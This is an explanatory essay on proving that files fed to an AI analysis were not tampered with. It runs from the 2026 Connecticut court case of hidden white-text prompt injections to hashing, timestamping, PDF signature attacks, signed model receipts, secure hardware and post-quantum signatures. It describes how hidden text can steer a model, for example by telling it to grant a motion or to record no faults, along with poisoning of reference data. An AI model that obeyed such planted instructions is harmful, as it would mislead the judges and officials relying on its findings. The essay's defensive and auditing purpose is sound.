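# Certifying that the inputs to an AI analysis were not tampered with

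## What is to be shown, and to whom

Courts, regulators and companies now use AI systems to read documents, photographs and datasets that other people supply, and they act on the resulting summaries and findings. Anyone who can alter a file before it reaches the model can try to change the result, so someone may have to certify that nobody tampered with the files. Such a certificate is a signed statement of what the signer checked, how they checked it, and what tampering is still possible. Before anyone can sign or judge one, they have to settle what "not tampered with" means, because people use the phrase to mean several things. A court case from the summer of 2026 shows how much those meanings can differ.

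### The Connecticut filing

On 24 July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion for default in the Connecticut Superior Court. He had put white text on the white page under the heading and again at the end. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that it was in 3-point type. The text directed any AI system that reviewed the motion to agree with the motion and to treat a clerk's earlier denial of his request as an error to correct. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

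A person found the text by noticing odd stretches of extra white space in both filings. According to *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), an alert from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, it was the judge, Walter M. Spader Jr., who noticed them while working through the docket on paper. Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026) gives the same account, while 404 Media credits "someone working for the court". On 31 July the court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. He hid more on 3 and 4 August, this time jokes and a link to a video, according to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026).

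The instructions never reached a model at the court. Kumar and Kumar (2026) point out in *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings and that Spader had decided the motion from a printed copy. He still imposed a sanction for the attempt. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes at length from his decision of 6 August, which starts from the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Text that only a machine will read breaks that premise, and Spader likened it to a private message to the judge that the other side can neither see nor answer.

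Spader had no specific rule to apply. Connecticut had adopted rules on generative AI only months earlier, and they took effect in June 2026. Their drafters were worried about invented citations, so the rules require filers to verify the output of AI tools. They do not cover a filer who plants something for another person's tool to process. Spader relied on the older duties of good faith and candour and on the court's authority over its own proceedings. He withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. Elliott can continue the case but must file on paper, in person, at the clerk's office.

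Elliott called the hidden text an "audit". Some of the court's orders had consisted of the single word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read his pleadings. He told 404 Media that only two things could have happened: either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI system read the text and so proved that it was reading his filings. In fact, a human found it. A model could also read the text and ignore it, in which case Elliott would learn nothing. 404 Media tested this with a single upload of the motion to ChatGPT, asking for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion and, when the reporters asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored them. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions tests by lawyers in which some models flagged such text and others did not.

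Elliott was right on one point, his objection that light grey text could survive on a paper filing that a clerk later scans. Scanning makes the page digital again, which weakens the law firm Alston & Bird's argument that the sanction prevents future injections because the tactic is inherently digital.

Two lawyers in Brazil had already tried the same trick on a court that did use AI. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) reports that they used white-on-white text to ask for only a superficial challenge to their petition and none to the supporting documents. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the court's system detected the text and the court fined them. Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Brazilian decision, then cited it in support of his own.

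### From the source to the answer

Both courts were dealing with a few pages from a party they already had reason to watch. Many organisations deal with more material. Suppose a company under investigation gives its regulator 1,000 PDFs and 200 photographs, and the regulator's AI system analyses them to find out whether the company kept its equipment in safe repair. The regulator uses the system because nobody there will read all 1,000 documents.

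The files pass through a pipeline that runs from the source through capture, storage and conversion to the text or pixels the model receives, and on to its output. It starts with people, such as the engineers who wrote inspection reports, the contractors who sent invoices, the customers who complained and whoever held the camera. At capture, a camera, a scanner or a word processor turns their work into a file. A staged scene or a doctored printout can enter at this step and leave no digital trace. The company stores the files on its servers, sometimes for years, until somebody collects them and uploads them to the regulator, which stores them again.

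Software then converts the files into text and pixels, which are what a model takes in. It extracts the text from each PDF or renders the pages as images, and it often shrinks the photographs as well. A PDF can contain text that isn't visible on the page, and conversion may pass that text on too. *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a warning by Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, from about a year before the Connecticut case, points out that an AI assistant reads the full text layer of a court brief, including any text the judge can't see. The model then receives the converted material with the regulator's instructions, and perhaps reference documents for comparison, and produces a list of defects for an official to read.

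*When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) describes how AI tools change the work of investigators who use public sources. A source used to go straight to an analyst, who questioned it and wrote an assessment. When an AI tool selects, translates and ranks the material before the analyst sees any of it, a dishonest source can influence the tool and no longer has to persuade the analyst.

### How an input can steer a model

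Elliott used prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the regulator's delivery, this might be a line of white text in a contractor's inspection report instructing any AI system to record no faults. People have used prompt injection in job applications and academic manuscripts as well as in court.

It can work because the regulator's instructions and the contractor's report reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing built into the model marks where the instructions stop and the evidence begins. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, or label the rest as data, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such measures as laying a distinction over a technology that inherently has none. SQL injection is an older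 attack in which a database runs typed-in data as a command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping data and commands apart. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports that the agency warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a complete remedy.

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that changes a model's answer while looking harmless to a person. It contains no instruction. For example, somebody could shift the colours of a few thousand pixels in a photograph of a cracked valve, too slightly for an official to notice, so that the model classes the valve as sound. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places such changes in a broader category called evasion. It also gives an example that doesn't involve altering a digital file, in which stray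 markings on a road mislead a driverless car and may send it towards oncoming traffic. A human driver could see the markings but would ignore them.

Data poisoning alters the data that developers train a model on, or the collection that the model looks things up in, rather than the files under analysis, to change the model's later behaviour. If the regulator's system compares each valve with a library of past inspections, an attacker could add false entries in which badly worn valves passed. The model would then reach the wrong verdict on the company's genuine photographs. NIST's scientists say that developers have no foolproof defence against adversarial attacks on AI in general, including poisoning, which is one reason a certificate has to list which attacks remain possible.

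### Four claims in one phrase

When an official asks whether anyone tampered with the 1,200 files, the answer may involve any of four separate claims:

- Integrity: the files have not changed since a stated moment.
- Provenance: the files come from the stated source.
- Content: the files contain nothing that steers the model unseen.
- Completeness: the analysis used exactly these files and left none out.

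Integrity and provenance concern a file's history, so a checker can establish both without interpreting the file's contents. The usual tools are hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The content claim concerns the contents themselves, and no record of the file's history can settle it.

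Elliott's motion shows the gap. Suppose he had signed it digitally and the court had computed its hash on arrival. A year later the hash would still match and the signature would still verify, because the file would be genuine and unaltered, but it would still contain the injection Elliott wrote. The hash and signature would cover the hidden white text as well as the black text. Once the injection was discovered, the signature would tie Elliott to the hidden lines, but it would not protect a model reading the motion.

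The content claim can also be true when the integrity claim is false. For example, an employee might delete a damaging paragraph from a stored inspection report, leaving text that contains no instruction or trick.

An integrity claim covers only changes made after a stated moment. If the regulator hashes the files when they arrive, the claim does not cover anything the company did to them before that. If the certificate omits the moment, readers may assume that the files are as their authors first wrote them, which hashes taken on arrival cannot establish.

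The hardest word in the content claim is "unseen". Spader remarked that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words that everyone could answer. That works for a motion that a judge reads in full. But in a delivery of 1,000 PDFs, somebody could print an instruction to AI systems in ordinary black type on page 40 of a maintenance manual, and no person might ever open that page. A certificate limited to text that the human eye cannot detect would be accurate about this manual but of little help to the regulator. A better certificate would explicitly cover any text addressed to a model, whether or not a person could see it.

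Completeness means that the model received everything the company delivered. It fails if the regulator's software skips twelve files it could not open, even though nobody meant any harm. It does not cover documents the company never handed over, which the regulator would need other ways to discover.

All four claims can be true of a file whose contents are false. If an inspector wrote that a valve was sound, knowing that it was cracked, the lie is in plain view and deceives both the official and the model. The usual remedy is to check the evidence against other evidence. Dekens makes the same distinction between a false source, which is meant to convince the reader, and an injection, which is meant to give instructions to the reader's AI. The four claims can also be true despite data poisoning, because they concern the 1,200 files, while poisoning affects the training data or the reference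 library. An assurance about the whole analysis requires a separate check of those.

### Who might tamper

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a summary of NIST's taxonomy by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Capability, meaning which stages of the pipeline a person can reach, is the most useful of these for a certificate. In the table below, the insider is someone at the company or the regulator with access to stored files, and the operator is whoever runs the regulator's AI system.

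| Possible tamperer | Integrity | Provenance | Content | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (the company) | Can break it only if the stated moment is earlier than delivery | Can backdate a file or name a false author | Can plant text or alter a photograph | Can send files that the software fails to open |
| Outsider whose text the company passes on | No access | Can forge the sender of a letter | Can plant text in a letter or invoice | No access |
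| Insider | Can edit stored files | Can slip in a file under the company's name | Can add an injection to a stored file | Can delete files |
| Operator | Can edit both the files and the records of them | Can relabel files | Can add text during conversion | Can choose what the model reads |

The outsider is easiest to forget because the person who hands over the file is innocent. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC* quotes the agency's example of a bank whose customers ask an AI assistant about their money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference line, which neither the bank nor the customer wrote. Similarly, the company could pass on a contractor's invoice it had never examined and truthfully swear that it had altered nothing. Its oath would support the integrity claim but not the content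 claim. Spader saw the same risk in litigation, where an opponent's documents, a witness statement or an expert report can carry hidden text. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) advises firms to treat every external document as untrusted.

An insider and an operator can do much the same damage, but the operator keeps the records that an insider would usually have to get past. The operator also writes the instructions that go to the model with the files, and a slanted instruction can spoil an analysis of 1,200 untampered inputs.

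### Who relies on the certificate

The officials who will decide whether to fine the company are the first to rely on the certificate. The company also relies on it, since it could be fined because of a wrong finding, and so does any court that hears an appeal. The officials worry about tampering by the company and its contractors, while the company worries about the regulator's staff and how they ran the system. A certificate from the regulator's own AI team may therefore satisfy the officials but do little to reassure the company, which has to treat that team as possible tamperers.

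An honest operator may be wrong too. Harris Beach Murtha warns lawyers that a hidden command can skew a summary without any sign of why, and Dekens expects the typical result to be a plausible answer that misdirects the next step of an inquiry. In either case, the operator sees a clean list of defects. An operator's sincerity doesn't make a statement more reliable when it concerns something the operator could not have noticed, so a reader needs to know which checks the operator ran.

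In May 2026 Thomas O. Farrish, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut, ordered an environmental group that is suing Shell to hand over the prompts its expert witness, Naomi Oreskes, had used in preparing her report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls it apparently the first federal decision of its kind. According to The Initial Report (2026), the defendants argued that an AI workflow had helped identify documents for the report, and the court treated that searching and narrowing as part of the expert's method. The dispute involves the completeness claim, because the defendants wanted to see how the set of documents was narrowed before Oreskes drew conclusions from it. The district court has stayed the order while it considers the group's objection, so the law remains unsettled.

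Elliott had used dishonest means to ask a similar question, about what had read his pleadings, and the court itself answered that no AI had. The company in the regulator's case could ask the question openly. To give more than an assurance, the regulator would need a record, made when the files arrived, that the company could check against its own copies.

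## Recording which files arrived and which the model was given

The regulator can make that record in an afternoon with ordinary software. The order of the steps matters, because each one covers only what happens after it.

### Hashing the delivery

The first step is to compute a hash of every file before anyone opens, renames or converts it. The usual function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes.

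An older hash function isn't secure enough, because the company itself might tamper with the files. To replace a file that someone else wrote, a tamperer has to match an existing hash. The company's task is easier because it can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one together, adjust both until their hashes agree, then deliver one and later produce the other. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI made two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, which many systems still used. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256.

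The company should also hash the files before it sends them, and deliver its list of hashes separately. If its list matches the regulator's, nothing changed on the way. The comparison also protects the company, since otherwise someone at the regulator could alter a report before hashing it.

### One root for 1,200 files

A list of 1,200 hashes takes up 38,400 bytes, so the regulator could simply sign the list. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, condenses the list into a single hash. It also lets the regulator prove that one file belongs to the delivery without revealing the whole list.

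The software lists the 1,200 hashes in order, pairs neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. This leaves 600 hashes, and the software repeats the process until only one, the root, remains. When a row has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unpaired. A change to any of the 1,200 files changes the root.

Suppose a court hearing the company's appeal wants to know whether inspection report 417 was in the delivery. The regulator hands over the report and 11 hashes, one for each round of pairing. The first is the hash that was paired with the report's own, the second is the hash that was paired with the result, and so on. The court hashes the report, combines the result with each of the 11 hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 352 bytes. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of files, so a delivery of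 a million files would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The regulator should sign the number of files along with the root. Some designs, including Bitcoin's, repeat the last hash when a row has an odd number of hashes, so a list with its last entry repeated can have the same root as the original list. A signed count distinguishes the two. It also gives anyone checking for missing files a number to start from.

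### Fixing the date

A signature on the root identifies who vouched for it, but the signer can write any date. An operator who edits a report in March can recompute the hashes, rebuild the tree, sign the new root and date the signature January.

To prevent this, the regulator sends the root to an independent timestamping authority on the day the files arrive. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for such requests, the authority receives the hash but not the files, adds the time and signs the two together. After that, an operator would have to break SHA-256 or corrupt the authority to pass off an edited file as part of the January delivery.

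A timestamp proves that a root existed at a certain time, but not that it was the only one. A dishonest operator could have two roots stamped on the same morning, one for the genuine files and one for a doctored set, and decide later which to produce. A public log makes this harder. Its keeper can only add entries, and outsiders hold copies, so the company could look for a second entry under the same case number. An even simpler safeguard is for the company to countersign the root at delivery and keep a copy. Some photographs also carry timestamps in their image credentials, but these don't date the delivery.

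### Where the intake record fails

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. If the files arrive on Monday and the regulator hashes them on Friday, after staff have loaded them into a review system, later checks will not detect that somebody deleted a paragraph on Wednesday. A certificate should therefore give the times of arrival and hashing, and name everyone who had access in between.

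Conversion causes a different problem because it changes a file's bytes and therefore its hash. A review system may re-save a PDF, shrink a photograph or remove its location data. A checker can't tell from the mismatch alone whether a program dropped a thumbnail or a person painted over a crack. The remedy is to store the original unchanged and record each conversion as a separate step, with hashes of the input and output and the program's name, version and settings. A checker can then repeat the conversion and compare the outputs. Some programs write the current time into every file they produce, so the checker has to exclude that field or the outputs won't match.

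Hashes can't reveal documents that the company held back. The regulator can look for gaps, such as skipped report numbers or an invoice for an inspection with no report. It can also require the company to hash its entire archive and hand over only the root when the investigation opens, before anyone has chosen what to disclose. If a damaging report surfaces later and its hash leads to that root, the company can't deny having had it. This works only if the company hashes the archive honestly.

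### PDFs that arrive with signatures

Some of the 1,000 PDFs may already carry their authors' digital signatures, and a viewer may mark them as valid. The regulator would still be wise to do its own checks.

A program can change a PDF by adding new material to the end of the file without altering the existing bytes, which is called incremental saving. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) explains that signatures are added the same way, which lets several people sign one contract. A signature covers only the bytes that its author signed, so when PDF viewing software finds later additions, it has to determine whether they are legitimate, like a second signature, or change what the reader sees.

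Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed in 2019 how often viewers got this wrong. They described three kinds of attack:

- In universal signature forgery, the signature's own data are damaged in a way that stops the viewer from checking it, and the viewer reports it as valid anyway.
- In an incremental saving attack, the forger adds content after signing and the viewer overlooks it.
- In signature wrapping, the forger moves the signed bytes aside and puts other content where the viewer looks.

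Of 22 desktop viewers, 21 fell for at least one of them.

The same group then devised shadow attacks, in which the forger prepares the document before the victim signs it. The forger hides a second version of some text, or of the whole document, in the file, and reveals it after the signing with a small addition. The three forms are called Hide, Replace and Hide-and-Replace. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* points out that most earlier attacks relied on malformed additions. Shadow attacks comply with the PDF standard, so a viewer can't reject the files as faulty. The attacks worked on 16 of the 29 viewers that the Bochum group tested.

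Vendors including Adobe have since released patches against both sets of attacks. The patches improve how viewing software validates signatures, but they don't protect an official who uses an old version, and they don't examine the rest of the document. The checker should validate signatures with current software and record its name and version. They should also recover the document as it stood when its author signed it, compare that with the latest version, and report any difference before the model is given either.

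A file can be made to show different contents without adding anything to it. Popescu (2012), in *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents*, built a single file that opens as a PDF or, if someone changes its extension, as a TIFF image with different contents. If a victim signs the PDF, the signature remains valid for the image because no bit has changed. A hash would match for the same reason. The intake list should therefore give each file's format, and the regulator's software should refuse files that are valid in two formats.

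Most of the delivered files will probably have no signatures to check. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) notes that research on signature attacks assumes a signed document, while most official papers that people exchange as PDFs are unsigned. General scanning tools can list signs of revision in such files, but the user has to interpret them.

### Logging what the model received

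By this point the regulator can prove which files arrived, but not which files its AI system analysed. The software might have skipped some, or cut off a long manual after page 50, so the regulator also needs a record of the run.

This log has to include everything in the model's context, meaning all the material the model works from when it writes an answer. That covers the converted text and images, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and any passages the software retrieved from the library of past inspections. The log should also name the exact model version and the settings that control randomness and length. It should list any files that failed to reach the model, because readers can't tell from the answer that those files were missing.

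Each entry can link the hash of the original file to the hash of its converted text, then to the full request sent to the model and its answer. A checker goes down the intake list and marks each of the 1,200 files as read, partly read or skipped. The defendants in the Shell case wanted something similar for the documents behind Oreskes's report.

The model version is hard to establish from the outside. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. Performance differed from the official service by as much as 47%, and about 46% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity. The researchers who used these services presumably had no wish to deceive anyone, but they could still have recorded the wrong model, and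 so could a regulator that buys access through an intermediary.

To make deletions detectable, the software can put the hash of each entry into the next one, so that a missing entry breaks the chain. The operator could still rebuild the whole chain, so the final hash needs an outside timestamp as soon as the run ends. Even then, the company can't be sure that the log is accurate. The operator could have sent the model a slanted prompt and logged a neutral one from the start, and the false log would be internally consistent and correctly dated. There are four main ways to make the log more credible.

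### Signed receipts

If the regulator rents its model from an outside provider, the provider can sign for what it received and what it returned. In AEX, Guan's proposed extension to existing services, the regulator's software asks for a receipt when it sends a request and includes a nonce, a random number used only once. Both sides put the request into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and hash it with the nonce. The provider hashes its answer, signs the two hashes together and attaches the result. Anyone who has the request, the answer and the provider's public key can check that the request and answer belong together.

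The client decides whether the receipt covers the whole request, everything except named fields such as a tracking number, or only the fields the client lists. In the last case, the receipt also records which listed fields were absent, so an intermediary can't add one unnoticed. If a trusted intermediary is allowed to rewrite the request, it signs its own receipt linking the old version to the new.

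Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a hash chain that starts from the request:

chain₀ = hash(request, request as rewritten)

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash(i, pieceᵢ))

The full definition adds fixed labels so that nobody can present a hash made for one purpose as one made for another. The last value depends on the content, number and order of all the pieces. If the connection drops after the model has listed 30 of 45 defects, the final signature is missing and the software can report that the answer is incomplete.

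The receipt protects the company from a regulator swapping the prompt after the fact, because the regulator can't forge the provider's signature. But Guan cautions that the receipt doesn't prove that the provider ran a particular model, that it added no hidden prompt, or that the answer is true. A dishonest provider can sign a false receipt. Receipts take little computation, a few hashes and a signature per answer, but the provider has to agree to offer them, and AEX is so far a proposal with a prototype.

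Hashes can also reveal private information. Without a nonce, the same request always gives the same hash, so an outsider who sees the receipt can identify a short or predictable request by hashing likely guesses until one matches. A standard form in the intake tree can be identified the same way, which is a reason to include a secret random number in each file's hash before publishing anything.

### Authenticated prompts

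AEX treats each exchange separately, but an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, writes further prompts for itself. If told to find defects, it might prompt itself to search the invoices for valve repairs and then to open report 417. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes signing each of these prompts. An authenticated prompt contains its text, an identifier, a link to the prompt it came from, a policy and a signature over all of them. It also carries the original request, so a checker can trace any step back to the official who started the analysis.

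The policy sets out what the agent may touch. A new prompt may use only the resources that its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and it inherits everything that any of them forbids:

allowed(new) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

denied(new) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain. If the regulator bars the agent from personnel files at the start, no later prompt can grant access to them, whatever led the model to write it. A second hash chain covers the agent's accumulated working material, and each addition requires a signed request.

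Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in a representative set, without false alarms. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the system extends that company's platform, so this is a developer's test of its own design. Their claim that the chain verifies if and only if no tampering occurred is true only of changes to the chain itself, which is a more basic difficulty for the regulator. If the agent has permission to open a contractor's report and the report contains an injection, the text enters the chain as a legitimate result. If the model then leaves a fault off the list, it has used no forbidden resource, so the policy has nothing to block. Rajagopalan and Rao also suggest having a model score how far each new prompt drifts from the original request, but the search prompts in this case might look normal.

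*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) includes authenticated prompts among five controls for AI agents. With this control, software checks the integrity and origin of outside inputs before the model processes them, and each request can carry a signature derived from its source, its content or the policy that applies to it. An auditor can then verify the history of prompts. But that history only shows who sent what, so the contractor's report would still pass as authentic because the contractor really did send it.

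### Secure hardware

A receipt depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. Secure hardware shifts some of that trust to the chip's manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe how it proves what it is running. The person checking sends a fresh nonce. The hardware hashes the program it has loaded and signs that hash and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip:

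attestation = Sign(hash of code, nonce)

The checker compares the hash with that of the program they expected. The nonce shows that the attestation isn't an old one.

The formula doesn't include the input files, so a basic attestation would be the same whether the program read the genuine 1,200 files or a doctored set. For the attestation to be useful here, the program inside the protected area must also hash its inputs and its answer and have the hardware attest to these hashes. Duddu and He add such attestations for operations on each party's data and queries. Guan suggests having the protected program issue the AEX receipts.

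Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer processors and graphics chips with these features, and large models run on them with modest overhead. Their weak point is physical access. In October 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which an attacker fits a small device between the processor and its memory. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and those for the other two cost less than $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that a certain program ran in protected hardware. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips.

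Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections, so a software update is unlikely to end them. This is a problem if the regulator runs the analysis on its own machines, because the people the company suspects could open the hardware. Renting the hardware from a cloud provider helps, since a dishonest official would then need an accomplice in the data centre. A certificate that relies on an attestation should record where the machine was and who could physically access it. Duddu and He's threat model also excludes side-channel attacks, in which an observer infers secrets from timing or similar traces.

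### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a computation was done correctly without seeing its secret parts. It could prove that an answer came from a particular language model and a particular input, while the provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that define it) private. The checker doesn't need to trust the operator or a chip maker. Researchers have also built related proofs about training data.

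The obstacle is computation. Duddu and He put the reported overheads of running generative models under cryptographic protection, which includes zero-knowledge proofs, at hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). If the model wrote 500 tokens about each of the 1,200 files, or 600,000 in all, the job would occupy one machine for nearly four years at 200 seconds per token. The figure also covers methods that hide the data from the machine doing the work, which the regulator may not need, so a proof of correctness alone could take less time. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) reported producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be practical for one disputed finding, if the regulator used a model of that size and its provider cooperated, but hardly for the whole delivery.

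### Running the analysis again

The regulator could instead keep all the inputs and let someone else repeat the analysis. This needs no new cryptography and costs about as much as the first run. It needs the same model version, however, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of an appeal. The regulator can avoid that problem by using a model whose weights it can store.

Answers to identical inputs may still differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the machine adds up numbers. The order affects rounding, and a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses, after which the rest of the answer diverges. When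 the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

With an ordinary service, a checker should compare the findings rather than the wording, and repeat the run often enough to learn how much the findings normally vary. If ten repeats list between 40 and 44 defects and the regulator's original answer listed 12, the company or its rivals would have good reason to ask what was different about the original run. A single missing defect would be much harder to interpret.

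| Method | What it can establish | Whom the checker must trust | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | This request received this answer | The provider or other signer | Providers have to offer them |
| Secure hardware | This program ran, and with added attestations, on these inputs | The chip maker and whoever can reach the machine | Physical attacks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model and input gave this answer | Nobody, beyond the mathematics and the software | Computing time |
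| Running it again | The inputs lead to similar findings | Whoever repeats the run | Answers vary and models disappear |

Most regulators probably can't get more than a timestamped log with the provider's receipts at reasonable cost. They could then repeat the analysis for the findings the company disputes.

### How long the signatures last

An appeal may reach a court ten years after the delivery. By then, somebody may be able to forge the regulator's signature on a different root and give it the original date. Hash functions such as SHA-256 should remain secure, even against quantum computers. The signatures in common use are a greater worry, and several reasons for concern emerged in the second half of 2026.

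Many older documents carry RSA signatures, whose security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number into two primes. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* why ordinary computers still cannot break the widely used 2,048-bit keys.

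A forger may not need to factor an RSA key to fake its signatures. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers forged signatures for 1,024-bit keys using 1,380 years of processor time, spread over five months on many machines. The attack works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that most systems add before signing. *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that the technique lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier both to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor the keys. Kovacs describes 2,048-bit and larger keys as still secure.

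The regulator should no longer treat a 1,024-bit signature on one of the company's 2008 inspection reports as strong evidence of who wrote the report. An independent timestamp from the same year that doesn't rely on an equally weak key would restore much of the signature's value, because nobody could forge such signatures then.

On December 2, US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but don't pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency's guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible. An executive order from June already required high-value systems to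 use post-quantum signatures by 2031.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the post-quantum standards are not affected, but did not say which methods are. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Someone choosing a signature method today can't tell from this whether a particular older one, such as Ed25519, is safe. AEX requires support for Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature that a large quantum computer could break.

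The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard from NIST. It relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs a large quantum computer to work against the current standards, and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. The attack does suggest that larger keys add less security than experts had believed, and the panel expects others to improve on it. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards and that organisations should move to them faster. Newer schemes carry more risk. Earlier in the year, a researcher at Anthropic used AI to halve the effective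 key size of HAWK, a lattice signature that NIST is still considering.

CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. This advice is easy to follow for an intake record, because the regulator signs one root rather than 1,200 files. It can sign that root twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures are large, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but the record needs only one. Moving a whole organisation to new signature schemes is harder because signature keys are used in so many places, as Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* points out.

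Whatever the method, the regulator should renew the evidence before the old signature becomes forgeable. It sends the root, the signature and the original timestamp to an authority that uses a stronger scheme, and gets a new timestamp covering all three. A court in 2036 can then see that the record existed while its signature was still secure. A renewal after the method has failed would prove very little, because the record could have been forged before the renewal.

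These records would not remove a line of white text that a contractor had hidden in an inspection report, just as a signature would not have fixed Elliott's motion. But the log would show that the model was given the line, the provider's receipt would link the line to an answer that left out the cracked valve, and the regulator would have an exact copy of the line for an investigator to find.

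## Tracing photographs and documents to their source with signed credentials

The intake record starts on the day of delivery. Suppose one of the 200 photographs shows a valve in good condition, and the company says an inspector took it with a phone in March 2026. The regulator's hash would still match if an employee had made the picture with an image generator the night before delivery. To support the company's claim, the regulator needs a record that began inside the inspector's phone.

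The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the main standard for such records, which it calls Content Credentials. A camera or editing program attaches a signed credential to a file, and anyone can check it with free software. The current version of the standard, 2.4, came out in April 2026.

### How a phone makes a credential

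C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out the parts. If the inspector's phone supports the standard, its camera app goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the photograph, such as the time, the camera model and whether the image came from a camera or from AI.
2. It computes a hash of the photograph and adds that as another assertion. C2PA calls this the hard binding, because it ties the statements to one particular file.
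3. It gathers the hashes of all the assertions into a single record, the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It obtains a timestamp for the signature.
5. It packs everything into one block, the manifest, and embeds this in the image file. "Manifest" is the technical name for a credential.

The app adds the manifest to the file after computing the hash, so the hash has to leave out the bytes where the manifest will go. The manifest lists the positions of omitted bytes as exclusion ranges. Anyone can change the bytes in these ranges without invalidating the signature.

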